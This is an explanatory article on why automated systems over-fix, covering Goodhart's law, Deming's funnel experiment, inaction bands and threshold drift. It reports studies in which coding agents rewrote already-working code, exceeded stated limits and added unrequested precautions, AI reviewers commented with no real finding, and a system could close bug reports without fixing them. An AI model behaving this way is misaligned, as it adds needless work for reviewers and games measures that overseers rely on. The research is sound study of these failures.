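# Automated systems that over-fix, and objectives that tell them when to stop

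## What an instruction to fix problems leaves out

Over-fixing means acting on a fault, or changing more than the fault requires, when the expected benefit of the change is smaller than all its drawbacks combined. People do it, and so do automated systems. A controller on a production line may reset a machine after every small deviation. A program that repairs software may rewrite a whole function to correct one wrong character, and a program told to keep improving a text may go on swapping words long after readers can tell the versions apart. Such a system is usually following its instruction, which defines what counts as a problem or an improvement but not how much fixing or improving is enough.

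An objective is the quantity a system is meant to raise or lower. Designers can seldom use what they care about as the objective because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, desired outcomes are often hard to measure directly. Instead, they have the system optimise a proxy, a quantity they can measure. For example, a company that wants reliable software may use the number of open bug reports. Even if its software has for years been more reliable when fewer reports were open, that correlation does not show that the policy leaving the fewest reports open would produce the most reliable software.

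Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people use it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the point in 1975 about monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes a version in which any statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with the better-known version, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure.

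Many systems that over-fix run on language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to write and edit text, including code. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a file editor and a command line, to carry out a task step by step with little supervision. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure rewards or penalises the attempt, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. For code, the score often comes from a test suite, a set of small programs that each run part of the code and pass or fail.

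### Ten faults

Suppose a program has ten faults. The worst does 512 units of harm, and each of the others does half as much as the one before it, down to 1 unit. Every fix also does 5 units of harm, because someone has to review the change and it may break something else. Three systems work on the list, each trying to maximise a different score.

| Score | Faults fixed | Harm removed | Cost of fixes | Harm removed minus cost |
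|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults closed | 10 | 1,023 | 50 | 973 |
| Harm removed | 10 | 1,023 | 50 | 973 |
| Harm removed minus cost | 7 | 1,016 | 35 | 981 |

The system scored on how many faults it closes fixes all ten, since each one adds a point, but it has no reason to start with the worst. If time runs out after three fixes, it earns three points whether it has removed 7 units of harm or 896. A system scored on harm removed will fix the worst faults first. It will still fix all ten, because even the smallest adds to its score.

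Only the score that subtracts the cost of each fix, 5 units, gives the system a reason to stop. Fixing the seventh fault removes 8 units of harm for a net gain of 3, but fixing the eighth removes only 4 for a net loss of 1, so the system stops after the seventh. The last three fixes together would remove 7 units of harm at a cost of 15.

A loss of 8 units is small against a gain of 981 when there are only ten faults, but it grows with the number of small faults. Suppose there are a thousand more faults that do 1 unit of harm each. The system that subtracts costs still stops after seven fixes, with a net gain of 981 units. The other two fix the extra faults as well, which removes another 1,000 units of harm at a cost of another 5,000, and they end up 3,027 units worse off than if nobody had touched the software. The total harm removed still almost doubles, from 1,023 to 2,023, so anyone who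 watches only that figure will think the work is going well.

Edward Adams studied the service history of IBM's software in *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (*IBM Journal of Research and Development*, January 1984). He found that most of the benefit of installing fixes in advance came from a fairly small number of defects that caused trouble often and were found early. He also considered the work of preparing, distributing and installing fixes, and the new errors that some of them introduce. For most defects found after the code had been used for hundreds of months, he thought the typical user did better to wait for a problem and correct it then.

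The right place to stop depends on the cost of a fix. If each fix cost half a unit, all ten faults would be worth fixing, and "fix everything" would be a good instruction. At a cost of 10, the system should stop after six. The comparison also has to use expected harm. A cosmetic-looking fault with a one per cent chance of doing 1,000 units of harm has an expected harm of 10, so it is worth fixing at a cost of 5. People who defend thoroughness often have such faults in mind, and they are right that a system will stop too early if its estimates ignore rare disasters. The remedy is to estimate harm better, but a fix that costs more than the fault's expected harm is still not worth making.

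### Too small, too large, or wrongly measured

The last three fixes in the example address faults too small to matter. The faults exist, the repairs work, and the harm falls by exactly the amount recorded. A more accurate measure of harm would not help, because the system would still continue down the list to the smallest faults.

A system can also choose the right faults and make each fix too large. Take the fault that does 16 units of harm. If a one-line repair takes work equivalent to 5 units, the net gain is 11. If the system rewrites the surrounding file instead, and reviewing the rewrite takes work equivalent to 40 units, the same successful repair leaves a net loss of 24. A threshold for which faults to fix doesn't prevent this, because the fault was well worth fixing. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) use the term over-editing for cases in code where the model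 repairs the bug but rewrites more than the repair requires. They found it widespread among leading language models, including ones that repaired most bugs at the first attempt.

Goodhart's law usually refers to a different problem, in which a system optimizes a proxy until the proxy stops tracking the goal. Suppose nobody can observe the harm, so the company scores the system on the number of open bug reports. The system can then improve its score by closing reports without fixing anything. Subtracting a penalty for each change does not help, and may make matters worse, because closing a report unread incurs almost no penalty.

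Manheim and Garrabrant say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and they distinguish four ways this can happen. The simplest, called regressional, affects every inexact measure. If the proxy equals the goal plus random error, choosing the highest scores means choosing large errors along with large true values. For example, if the true harm of faults and the errors in measuring it both follow bell curves of the same width, a fault that scores 4 points above the average will, on average, be only 2 points above it in true harm.

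In the extremal kind, optimisation pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds, just as a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. The causal kind arises when somebody changes the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters grades, which makes the grades useless as a measure of learning without improving what students learn. The adversarial kind requires another party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate it with the (possibly legendary) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras.

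Optimising a proxy harder does not always harm the goal. In the bell-curve case the true value keeps rising with the score, but half as fast. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the outcome depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how often the gap is extremely large. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong one, where it does harm. Long tails make harm more likely, because the highest scores then come mostly from enormous errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also describes a benign case, in which the goal has the heavier tail and further optimisation remains useful.

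These results assume, among other simplifications, that the gap is statistically independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They found that dependence between the goal and the gap does not change the kind of effect when extreme values of both are rare. They also constructed an example in which only the gap has a heavy tail and over-optimisation occurs.

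All three failures fit Goodhart's law only loosely. A proxy that fails in Goodhart's sense usually omits something the designers could not measure, or something that changed because the system was pushing on it. "Harm removed" is a proxy for "harm removed minus cost", and in the ten-fault example the two rise together for seven fixes and then diverge. But the cost was 5 from the beginning, and the designers knew it and could have written it into the score. The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. Someone who treats over-fixing as a measurement problem will work on a better estimate of harm, and the system will still pursue trivial faults, only more accurately.

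### Four omissions

An instruction to fix problems typically doesn't specify the smallest fault worth fixing, the downside of making a change, any credit for doing nothing, or when to stop. These omissions overlap, because a system given the harm of each fault and the downside of each fix could calculate the smallest fault worth fixing, as the third system in the example does. Designers rarely have both numbers, but they can state a threshold directly instead.

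Even a rough account of costs can reverse a decision. The software engineering blog Shape of Code, in *cost effectiveness decision for fixing a known coding mistake* (2022), considers a developer who has noticed a mistake that no customer has yet reported. Fixing it now costs C_fix. Waiting means paying C_find + C_fix later, to track the mistake down again and then repair it. On that comparison the developer should always fix it now, since the second sum is always larger. But the code may disappear before anyone runs into the mistake. Let F be the likelihood that a customer reports a resulting fault in the next unit of time, and M the likelihood that someone deletes or rewrites the code in that time. The condition for fixing it now becomes

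C_fix < (C_find + C_fix) × F / M

Suppose the repair takes one hour and the later search would take four. If the code is ten times as likely to vanish as to produce a report, the right-hand side comes to half an hour, so the developer should leave the mistake alone. Under an instruction to fix all known mistakes, the developer would repair it anyway.

Credit for doing nothing matters most when the problem is already gone. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 200 reports of bugs that had already been correctly fixed. The agents still changed the working code in 35 to 65 per cent of cases, depending on the model, possibly because training mostly rewards making a change. Asking them to reproduce the bug first did not solve the problem. It helped to also tell them that, if the bug was absent, they should report this and change nothing.

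A threshold applies to each fault the system finds, whereas a stopping rule governs how long the system keeps looking, checking and adding precautions. In *ParanoiaEval*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite an old observation from the study of risk management, that mitigation (reducing a risk to an acceptable level) has no natural stopping point, and test whether it holds for coding agents. They wrote 200 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differed only in one fact, which determined how much precaution the work needed. Eight language models each attempted every task three times.

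In a quarter of the pairs, that fact was a stated limit, such as how many times to repeat a check or how widely to test. Agents exceeded the limit in 26.4 per cent of runs when the instruction included it, and went past the same point in 78.5 per cent when the instruction left it out. The larger figure doesn't show that all the extra work was wasteful, since nothing in those tasks ruled it out.

Other kinds of evidence had much less effect. In some pairs, the missing fact was that another party already handled the risk, such as an automated service that runs the tests on every change. Agents duplicated that party's work in 21.8 per cent of runs without the fact and 20.9 per cent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A recorded decision by the user to accept a risk, however, cut the extra work from 54.0 to 19.3 per cent. The limits and the users' decisions were in the instruction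 itself, while most of the other evidence was in the code, where the agent had to find it and work out what it implied. It therefore matters considerably whether the person giving the instruction writes such things down.

Tests seldom reveal the omission. Luo and colleagues report that 92.7 per cent of the runs in which agents did unnecessary work despite the evidence still passed the tests. Developers still noticed the unnecessary work. Twenty of them rated 800 runs that had completed the task, without knowing which model had produced each run or which runs the researchers had marked as excessive. They would have accepted the output unchanged in 38 per cent of runs with unnecessary work and 78 per cent of runs without it. Acceptance fell to 28 per cent when agents had overrun a stated limit.

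A limit of this sort takes one sentence to write. The people who instruct these systems know that repairs have downsides and that some faults don't matter, and most would say so if a colleague asked. Why do they leave the limit out of their instructions?

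## Adjusting a process that is already stable

People who fix things themselves seldom need to be told when to stop, because the work takes effort and they quit when it no longer seems worthwhile. A machinist told to keep a lathe on target will not halt the line to correct a deviation that no customer could detect. Factory engineers had to state the limit explicitly because they wanted written rules for adjusting machines and, later, controllers that adjusted them automatically. They found that a deviation may be chance variation, which adjustment makes worse, or may be real but too small to justify the cost of correcting it.

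### The funnel experiment

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who taught quality control to managers, used a funnel to show what happens when people correct chance variation. A participant drops marbles through the funnel onto a sheet of paper marked with a target. The marbles roll a little before they stop, so they scatter even when the funnel is directly over the target. After each drop, the participant may move the funnel to try to bring the next marble closer to the target. Reshef's *The Funnel Experiment* describes the four rules that Deming compared.

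To keep the arithmetic simple, we measure positions along a line with the target at zero. A marble dropped from position f stops at f + e, where e is a random error. The errors are independent and average zero, and their variance (the average squared error) is s².

The first rule is to leave the funnel over the target. Then f is always zero, each marble stops at e, and the variance of the results is s².

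Under the second rule, the participant moves the funnel from its last position to cancel the last miss. After a marble stops at f + e, the new position is f − (f + e), which is −e. The next marble, with a new error e′, stops at e′ − e. The variances of independent errors add even when one error is subtracted from the other, so the variance of the stopping point is 2s². The funnel was aimed correctly to begin with, and the participant has moved it by the size of an error that will not recur.

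Under the third rule, the participant also compensates for the last miss, but measures the correction from the target. A marble that stops at y sends the funnel to −y, and the next marble stops at e′ − y. Each drop adds another s² to the variance, and the marbles swing back and forth across the target more and more widely. Under the fourth rule, the participant places the funnel over the spot where the last marble stopped. The next one stops at y + e′, so the results follow a random walk, in which each step starts where the previous one ended. After n drops the variance is ns². Reshef compares this to training on the job, where each new worker copies the last one's habits, including the mistakes.

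| Rule | Variance at drop n (n > 1) | Mean squared miss, 15 drops | Largest miss, 15 drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the funnel over the target | s² | 7.6 | 5 |
| Cancel the last miss, from the last position | 2s² | 20.7 | 10 |
| Cancel the last miss, from the target | ns² | 84.7 | 16 |
| Place it over the last landing point | ns² | 17.8 | 7 |

The last two columns come from a run Deming published, which applied the same 15 random errors to every rule. Fifteen drops are too few to rank the rules reliably. The fourth rule looks better than the second here only because the errors happened to add up to almost zero. Over a longer run, its marbles would drift away from the target.

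A more cautious participant might cancel only a fraction g of each miss. The variance then settles at 2s²/(2 − g), which is 11 per cent above s² when g is 0.2 and 33 per cent above it when g is 0.5. Smaller corrections add less variance, but even they are worse than leaving the funnel alone.

Deming used the word "tampering" for adjustments to a process that is already stable. Automatic controllers can tamper too. Wang's *A Study of R2R Control Improvement Using Adjustment Limit to Reduce Frequency* discusses run-to-run controllers, which use the output of one production run to reset the process for the next. Resetting before every run increases the variation of a stable process, so Wang adds a limit on when the controller may adjust it.

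### Control limits

An operator who sees only where the marbles stop needs a way to tell whether the funnel has slipped. In the 1920s Walter Shewhart of Bell Labs introduced the control chart, a plot of successive measurements with a limit drawn on either side of their average. By convention, each limit lies three standard deviations from the average, where the standard deviation, s, is the square root of the variance (Shi, 2012, *Feedforward Control and Process Improvement for Some Time Series Disturbance Models*). The operator does nothing while the points stay within the limits and form no unusual pattern. If a point falls outside, the operator looks for a specific cause, such as a worn part, and removes it.

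If the errors follow a bell curve, only about one point in 370 falls outside the limits by chance, so a stable process rarely triggers a needless search. However, small changes take longer to detect. When the average shifts by one standard deviation, each point has a 2.3 per cent chance of falling outside, so the operator waits 44 points on average for a signal. Reshef describes the two possible mistakes as treating noise as a meaningful change and treating a meaningful change as noise. Wider limits make the first mistake rarer and the second more common.

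The limits have to come from the measured variation of the process, not from what customers will accept. If a stable process has a standard deviation of 1 and customers reject anything more than 1 unit off target, about 32 per cent of the output will be rejected. An operator who adjusts the process to cancel every miss raises that share to about 48 per cent. Only a fundamental change to the process, such as a better machine or more uniform material, will bring it below 32 per cent.

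For automatic control, Control Global's *Methods to assess whether a change warrants correction via controls* also recommends making a correction only when there is statistical evidence of a real change. Some automated research loops similarly compare an apparent improvement with measured noise before accepting it.

### Processes that drift

The funnel results depend on the errors being independent. In *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, MacGregor (1990) objected that errors are seldom independent in the continuous process industries, where active control had worked very well for decades. In a chemical plant, a deviation often persists, so the last error helps predict the next.

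In *Algorithmic Statistical Process Control*, Vander Wiel, Tucker and colleagues (1992) describe a General Electric plant that made polymer resin in batches. The reactors never emptied completely and the plant recycled its solvents, so each batch was affected by earlier ones. They estimated that in one reactor, about 86 per cent of the underlying deviation in viscosity carried over to the next batch. The rest of their model consisted of new disturbances and errors, such as laboratory measurement error, that did not carry over.

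In the extreme case, the whole deviation carries over, and each period adds an independent step with variance s². Without adjustment, the variance after n periods is ns². Cancelling the full deviation after each period, which is the funnel experiment's second rule, leaves only the newest step, with variance s². This rule doubles the variance of a stable process, but it is the best possible rule for a process that drifts this way if adjustments are free and measurements are exact.

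The size of the correction matters as well. The polymer plant's rule of thumb was that an extra gallon of catalyst raised viscosity by 0.75 units. Vander Wiel and colleagues first estimated the effect at about 1.1 units and, after analysing more data, settled on 1.5. An operator following the rule of thumb would add 4 gallons after a batch came out 3 units too low. If the true effect was 1.5 units a gallon, that would raise viscosity by 6 units and leave the process 3 units too high.

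### The inaction band

Even when a deviation is real and the right correction is known, making the correction may cost more than it saves. Adjusting a machine tool can mean stopping production and paying someone to reset it, which costs about as much for a small correction as for a large one. In 1963, George Box and Gwilym Jenkins showed that the cheapest policy is to leave the machine alone while its predicted deviation stays within a band around the target, as *A Bivariate Dead Band Process Adjustment Policy* (Del Castillo and Göb, 2019) recounts. Engineers call this a dead band and economists call it a range of inaction. The term used here is inaction band.

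A simplified model shows how wide the band should be. The process drifts as a continuous random walk with variance s² per unit of time. Being off target by x costs kx² per unit of time, so doubling the deviation quadruples the cost. Each adjustment costs C and returns the process exactly to the target. The operator adjusts only when the deviation reaches L in either direction.

The average wait between adjustments depends on how fast x² grows. Over a very short time, x moves up or down by a small step h with equal probability. The average of (x + h)² and (x − h)² is x² + h², so x² grows on average by the variance of the step, or s² per unit of time. Growing from zero to L², where the next adjustment is made, therefore takes L²/s² units of time on average. Dividing the cost of an adjustment, C, by that wait gives an adjustment cost of Cs²/L² per unit of time.

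The cost of being off target follows in the same way from x⁴. The average of (x + h)⁴ and (x − h)⁴ is x⁴ + 6x²h² + h⁴, and the last term is negligible for tiny steps. On average, then, x⁴ grows at a rate of 6s²x². Since it reaches L⁴ by the time of the adjustment, the values of x² accumulated over the wait must average L⁴/(6s²) in total. Dividing by the average wait gives a mean squared deviation of L²/6, which costs kL²/6 per unit of time. The total is

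Cs²/L² + kL²/6

A wider band reduces the first term and increases the second. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

L = (6Cs²/k)^(1/4)

The table shows the best band for several adjustment costs when s and k are both 1.

| Cost of an adjustment, C | Best L | Average wait | Total cost per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.78 | 7.75 | 2.58 |
| 1 | 1.57 | 2.45 | 0.82 |
| 0.001 | 0.278 | 0.077 | 0.026 |
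| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Because of the fourth root, the band shrinks much more slowly than the cost. Cutting C by a factor of 10,000, from 10 to 0.001, makes the band ten times narrower and adjustments a hundred times as frequent. At a cost of zero, the band vanishes and the best policy is to adjust continuously.

Economists reached the same formula by studying prices. A product's most profitable price drifts as costs and demand change, but changing the price has a fixed cost, called a menu cost. In *Optimal price setting with observation and menu costs*, Alvarez, Lippi and Paciello (2010) derive the fourth-root formula for a firm that can observe its most profitable price for free. The formula is an approximation for when menu costs are small, the firm discounts the future only a little, and there is no inflation. They describe it as essentially the result that Avinash Dixit obtained in 1991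 by a different argument.

The industrial version works from noisy measurements taken at intervals. Box and Alberto Luceño call it "bounded adjustment" in *Statistical control by monitoring and feedback adjustment* (1997). In the Box and Jenkins policy, the engineer compares the band with a forecast of the next deviation, which is less affected by random error than the latest measurement is. The resulting chart resembles a Shewhart chart, but the width of its band depends on the costs of adjusting and of being off target, whereas Shewhart's limits depend only on the variation of the process.

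Del Castillo and Göb report two further results from the 1990s that qualify the formula. First, the band should widen towards the end of a production run, since a late adjustment has less time to recover its cost. Second, a band remains optimal even when adjustments have no fixed cost, if they are subject to error. For example, a correction that may miss by 2 units could worsen a deviation of half a unit.

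Surveys of firms fit the idea that people often check things and then leave them alone. According to Alvarez and colleagues, the median firm in the euro area reviewed its main price a little under three times a year and changed it about once. They warn that the surveys measure these frequencies imprecisely, but firms reviewed prices more often than they changed them across the countries studied. In their model, if reviewing a price is costly but changing it is free, every review ends in a change.

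### When action becomes cheap

For a person, C includes effort. Diaby and Morozumi (2019) point out in *Sectoral Heterogeneities in Price Rigidity and Returns to Scale* that material costs such as printing do not seem to be the main obstacle to changing a price. Staff time and the work of calculating the new price may matter more. A shopkeeper who has to do that work will ignore a one-penny discrepancy without being told to. A program that calculates and posts prices removes most of the effort, and with it the shopkeeper's unstated threshold for changing a price.

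This would explain why people leave limits out of their instructions. Telling a person to "keep it on target" implies a limit, because whoever does the work bears at least part of the burden. The same instruction implies no such limit when it is given to a system that can act with almost no effort.

Adjusting more often is not necessarily over-fixing. If 0.001 is the full cost of an adjustment, it is correct for a system to adjust a hundred times as often as a person did, and the total cost falls from 2.58 to 0.026. This was nearly the case at the polymer plant, where a moderate change in the amount of catalyst cost almost nothing compared with an off-target batch. Vander Wiel and colleagues therefore chose a control rule that minimised squared deviations and assigned no cost to adjusting.

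A controller will adjust too often if its objective leaves out the costs its adjustments impose on other people. Suppose each adjustment costs the controller's operator 0.001 and costs the staff who must check its effects 10. If the objective contains only the 0.001, the controller will adjust about 13 times per unit of time. This costs the staff 129 per unit of time, while the remaining deviations cost only 0.013. With both costs in its objective, the controller would adjust once every 7.75 units of time, for a total cost of 2.58 per unit of time. Leaving out the staff's cost makes the total 50 times as high. If the objective sets the cost of adjusting to zero, the staff's cost has no upper limit in this model, and in practice only the controller's speed limits it.

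Managers also over-adjust stable processes. The Deming Institute lists common forms of this tampering, such as changing company policy after the latest employee satisfaction survey or resetting a quota to match current output. Deming thought managers did this because they misread chance variation, which is enough to explain the harm. But acting on the misreading also takes them little effort, since a manager can announce a new quota in a minute while other people spend weeks adapting to it.

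A coding agent that rewrites a file and leaves the developer to review it divides the costs in the same way. But the calculation assumes that the controller minimises the costs in its objective. A language model whose training rewarded changes may keep making them even when told that reviewing them takes people's time.

If a system does respond to its objective, including even a bad estimate of the missing adjustment cost, C, is far better than leaving it out. A band based on double or half the true C raises the total cost by only 6 per cent, and an error by a factor of ten raises it by 74 per cent.

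Designers who cannot put a figure on the cost of an adjustment can instead choose a band by its consequences. *Choice of Repeated and Bounded Adjustment Schemes* (Luceño, Puig-Pey and Gonzalez, 1996) suggests comparing how far each scheme lets the process stray with how often it requires measurements and adjustments. In the simple model with s = 1, a band of 1 means an adjustment every unit of time and a mean squared deviation of 0.17. A band of 2 means an adjustment every 4 units and a mean squared deviation of 0.67, and a band of 3 means one every 9 units and 1.5. A designer who picks the band of 2 has in effect set the cost of an adjustment at 2.7 times k, and can ask the people affected whether that seems reasonable.

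### Bands that are too wide

Under the formula, adjusting too rarely costs as much as adjusting too often. When C is 10, the best band is 2.78, and a band ten times too wide or ten times too narrow costs 129 per unit of time. With the wide band, almost all of that cost comes from uncorrected drift, because the operator adjusts only once every 775 units of time on average.

Effort can also produce this error, because an operator who finds adjustments tiresome may tolerate a deviation that costs customers much more than the adjustment would cost the factory. The operator decides when to adjust based on inconvenience, which may be far below or far above the full burden of an adjustment. A controller that can adjust with little effort can therefore do better than a person, provided its objective includes both the harm deviations do to customers and the burden adjustments place on staff.

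Control limits can also delay necessary corrections if a plant relies on them alone. Before the work by Vander Wiel and colleagues, the polymer plant generally changed the catalyst only when a batch fell outside the limits on a Shewhart chart, and then by a single gallon. Each gallon changed viscosity by 1.5 units, so a drift of 6 units would take four such signals to correct, and the plant would make off-target resin in the meantime. Vander Wiel and colleagues proposed adjusting continually for the predictable part of the drift while keeping a control chart on the adjusted process. Without the chart, the adjustments might hide a failing part for months.

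## Looking for faults when serious ones are scarce

An inaction band is a fixed number, so it stays the same however well a process has been running. Instructions to fix problems often set their limit with a word instead, such as "serious" or "unsafe", and whoever follows them has to judge which cases qualify. If that judgement depends on the other cases in view, fixing the worst ones will lower the significance threshold, the smallest fault a system is supposed to act on. In the ten-fault program, a fault that does 4 units of harm looks minor beside one that does 512, but it is the worst fault left once the system has repaired the seven larger ones.

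### Dots, faces and research proposals

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) describes seven experiments that tested whether people's thresholds move in this way. In the first, 21 Harvard students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, and decided whether each was blue. The colours ranged from very purple to very blue. For some students, half the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout. For the rest, that share was 50 per cent for the first 200 dots, fell in steps over the next 150, and then stayed at 6 per cent.

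When blue dots became rare, students began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students who saw a constant mix judged the colours the same way throughout. Levari and colleagues named this effect prevalence-induced concept change. As examples of a concept become rarer, people widen the concept to include cases they used to leave out.

| What the experimenters changed | Students analysed | Result |
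|---|---|---|
| Warned students that blue dots would become less common | 39 | The concept still widened |
| Asked some students to judge consistently, and offered some of those a prize | 91 | It widened in every group that saw fewer blue dots |
| Cut the blue share suddenly for some students | 37 | It widened about as much as after a gradual cut |
| Raised the blue share from 6 to 50 per cent | 22 | The concept narrowed |
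| Replaced the dots with 800 computer-generated faces, and made threatening ones rarer | 48 | Students saw threats in faces they had earlier passed |

The prize was $10 for each of the five most consistent students. The researchers measured its effect with a coefficient from a statistical model, which compares how a group's judgements changed over time with how the constant-mix group's changed. The coefficient does not translate directly into a percentage of dots. It was 22.0 for students with no special instruction, 27.8 for those asked to be consistent, and 15.3 for those who also had a chance of the prize. The request alone did not help, but the request and the prize together gave a coefficient about 30 per cent lower than with no special instruction.

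In the last experiment, participants acted as members of an ethics board and decided whether to allow each of 240 proposed studies. After the first 96, unethical proposals became rarer for some participants, who then rejected more of the ambiguous proposals.

Widening a concept is sometimes reasonable. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper should accept speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones run out, but a radiologist should not start calling healthy tissue a tumour because tumours have become rare. For faults, the right threshold depends on the effort and risk of a fix, and a threshold that falls because the large faults have gone does not reflect either.

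### Why people's thresholds move

*Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) discusses an explanation based on range–frequency theory, which holds that people judge an item partly by where it falls between the extremes they have seen and partly by its rank among the items they have seen.

A simple version shows how this could widen a concept. Let colours run from 0 (most purple) to 1 (most blue), and suppose that a person averages a dot's position and its rank, and calls it blue if the average is above 0.5. While the colours are evenly spread, a dot at 0.4 has a position of 0.4 and ranks above 40 per cent of the dots, so the person calls it not blue. Now let 94 per cent of the dots come from the purple half. A dot at position x in that half ranks above a share 1.88x of all dots, so the dot at 0.4 ranks above 75 per cent of them. Its average rises to 0.58, and the person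 calls it blue. The boundary is where

(x + 1.88x) / 2 = 0.5

which gives x = 0.35. The person's boundary has moved from 0.5 to 0.35 although the rule has stayed the same. Albrecht and Spektor cite later work by Levari that supports this account. When he also extended the range of the rare category, so that ambiguous items kept their relative position, the effect shrank or disappeared.

A rival account, which requires no change in the concept, holds that the stimuli and responses just before a judgement bias that judgement. For example, a dot looks bluer straight after a very purple one. These biases operate even when the mix is constant, but when most dots are purple, they shift judgements mainly in one direction. Researchers who modelled the biases could use people's behaviour while the mix was fixed to predict how far their judgements would shift when it changed. If this account is right,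 an inspector's threshold may recover soon after a few serious cases appear, because nothing lasting has changed.

Both accounts must also fit an older finding that points the other way. People who search for rare targets, such as weapons in luggage, usually become stricter about what counts as a target and miss more of them. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, traced the difference to feedback. They analysed 51 people who judged dots under two conditions, with the share of blue dots falling from 50 to 10 per cent in both. As blue dots became rare, people became stricter about what counted as blue if they learned after each dot whether they had been right, and looser if they did not.

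Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "yes" less often and compensate by saying it more, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and say "yes" less. In a second experiment, which used shapes instead of colours, people who started with the feedback condition stayed strict afterwards.

This suggests that an inspector who never learns which reports were useful is likely to report more and more trivial faults. But feedback can also raise the threshold for reporting too far if a missed fault is much worse than a false alarm, as in luggage screening.

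### Tests on machines

Albrecht and Spektor tested whether a simple learning system widens its categories as people do. They trained a long short-term memory network, a neural network that processes items in order and carries some information forward from earlier ones, on 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1. Each number was labelled according to whether it fell in the upper or lower half of that range. In the main version, the first 500 numbers came equally from both halves, and 90 per cent of the remaining 500 came from the lower half.

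The trained network showed no bias on a balanced test. When only 161 of 999 test numbers came from the upper half, it correctly classified almost all of the common category but only 61 per cent of the rare one. It assigned ambiguous cases to the common category, whereas people in the dot experiments had extended the rare category to include them.

We would expect this from training that minimises errors. Suppose an item fits both categories equally well. If nine in ten items belong to the common category, so will nine in ten of these ambiguous items, and the best guess is the common category. The network also learned from correct labels, so it was more like the participants in Lyu and colleagues' study who received feedback, and they moved in the same direction.

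The network had a single unit in its memory layer. Albrecht and Spektor got similar results with larger networks, but none resembled a language model trained on a large amount of text and following a written instruction to look for serious faults. Their result shows that learning from a sequence does not by itself produce the human effect.

Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, gave three language models numbered lists that mixed harmful and harmless sentences from social media, and asked which sentences were harmful. The models did best when about a quarter of the sentences were harmful, and worse when very few were. They also found a smaller share of the harmful sentences as the lists grew longer.

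The same models flagged far too many sentences when given one at a time. In a collection where 11 per cent of the sentences were toxic, Llama-3 flagged 37 per cent, although its instructions were to answer "no" if unsure. It caught 98 per cent of the toxic sentences, but only 28 per cent of its flags were correct. On a sample where half the sentences were toxic, 76 per cent of its flags were correct.

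Llama-3 judged each sentence alone, so the mix of toxic and harmless sentences cannot have influenced its threshold. Its flags became less accurate because there were more harmless sentences to flag by mistake. Its results imply that it wrongly flagged about 30 per cent of harmless sentences. If only 10 sentences in 1,000 were toxic, it would flag nearly all 10 along with about 300 harmless ones, and only 3 per cent of its flags would be correct.

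Even if a code reviewer's threshold for reporting faults stays the same, a growing share of its reports will be false or trivial as developers fix the real faults. Someone who sees only the reports could easily conclude that the reviewer's standards have slipped.

Neither study shows whether current models start counting milder faults as serious as they work. Ghorbanpour and Fraser tested models with seven or eight billion parameters, which were much weaker than the leading models of 2026. They also compared separate lists with different mixes, whereas a drifting threshold would appear during one long task. A direct test would show a model the same borderline faults early and late in a session. Serious faults would become rare in some sessions and stay common in others, as blue dots did for the students.

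### Reviewers that always find something

Automated code reviewers can report trivial faults for simpler reasons. In code review, a developer reads and comments on a colleague's proposed change, called a pull request on the code-hosting site GitHub, before it joins the shared code. Many teams now have a language model comment as well. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company and found that those who used AI for review did not have less difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes.

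Some tools comment whether or not they have found a fault. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 AI review tools that run automatically on GitHub. The most popular one analyses a pull request file by file and posts a comment after each file. Another has a setting that makes it comment even when it finds no issues. One sample prompt includes an instruction to check for "any confusions" in the changed code, but no threshold for how confusing something must be to deserve a comment.

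Sun and colleagues analysed 2,831 comments from the most popular tool. They found that 16 per cent identified no issue and made no suggestion, and another 25 per cent gave only general advice, such as telling a developer to test thoroughly. Human comments from the same projects were just as likely to contain no suggestion, often because they were praise, but under 4 per cent gave only general advice.

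A quota can have the same effect. Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, tested ways to make language models more reliable in industrial work. In one method, the model drafts a project plan, identifies "exactly three" flaws in it, and then writes a corrected version. The researchers fixed the number so that the model could not offer an empty critique and anyone could check whether it had finished the step.

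That concern is reasonable, since a reviewer who is always allowed to answer "no problems" can do so without looking. But the right number of flaws to report depends on the draft. Suppose a reviewer has to report three faults in the ten-fault program each week, and developers fix whatever it reports at a cost of 5 units per fault. The first two reviews cover the six worst faults. The third covers faults that do 8, 4 and 2 units of harm, so fixing them removes 14 units of harm at a cost of 15. By the fourth week only the 1-unit fault remains, and the reviewer has to invent two more.

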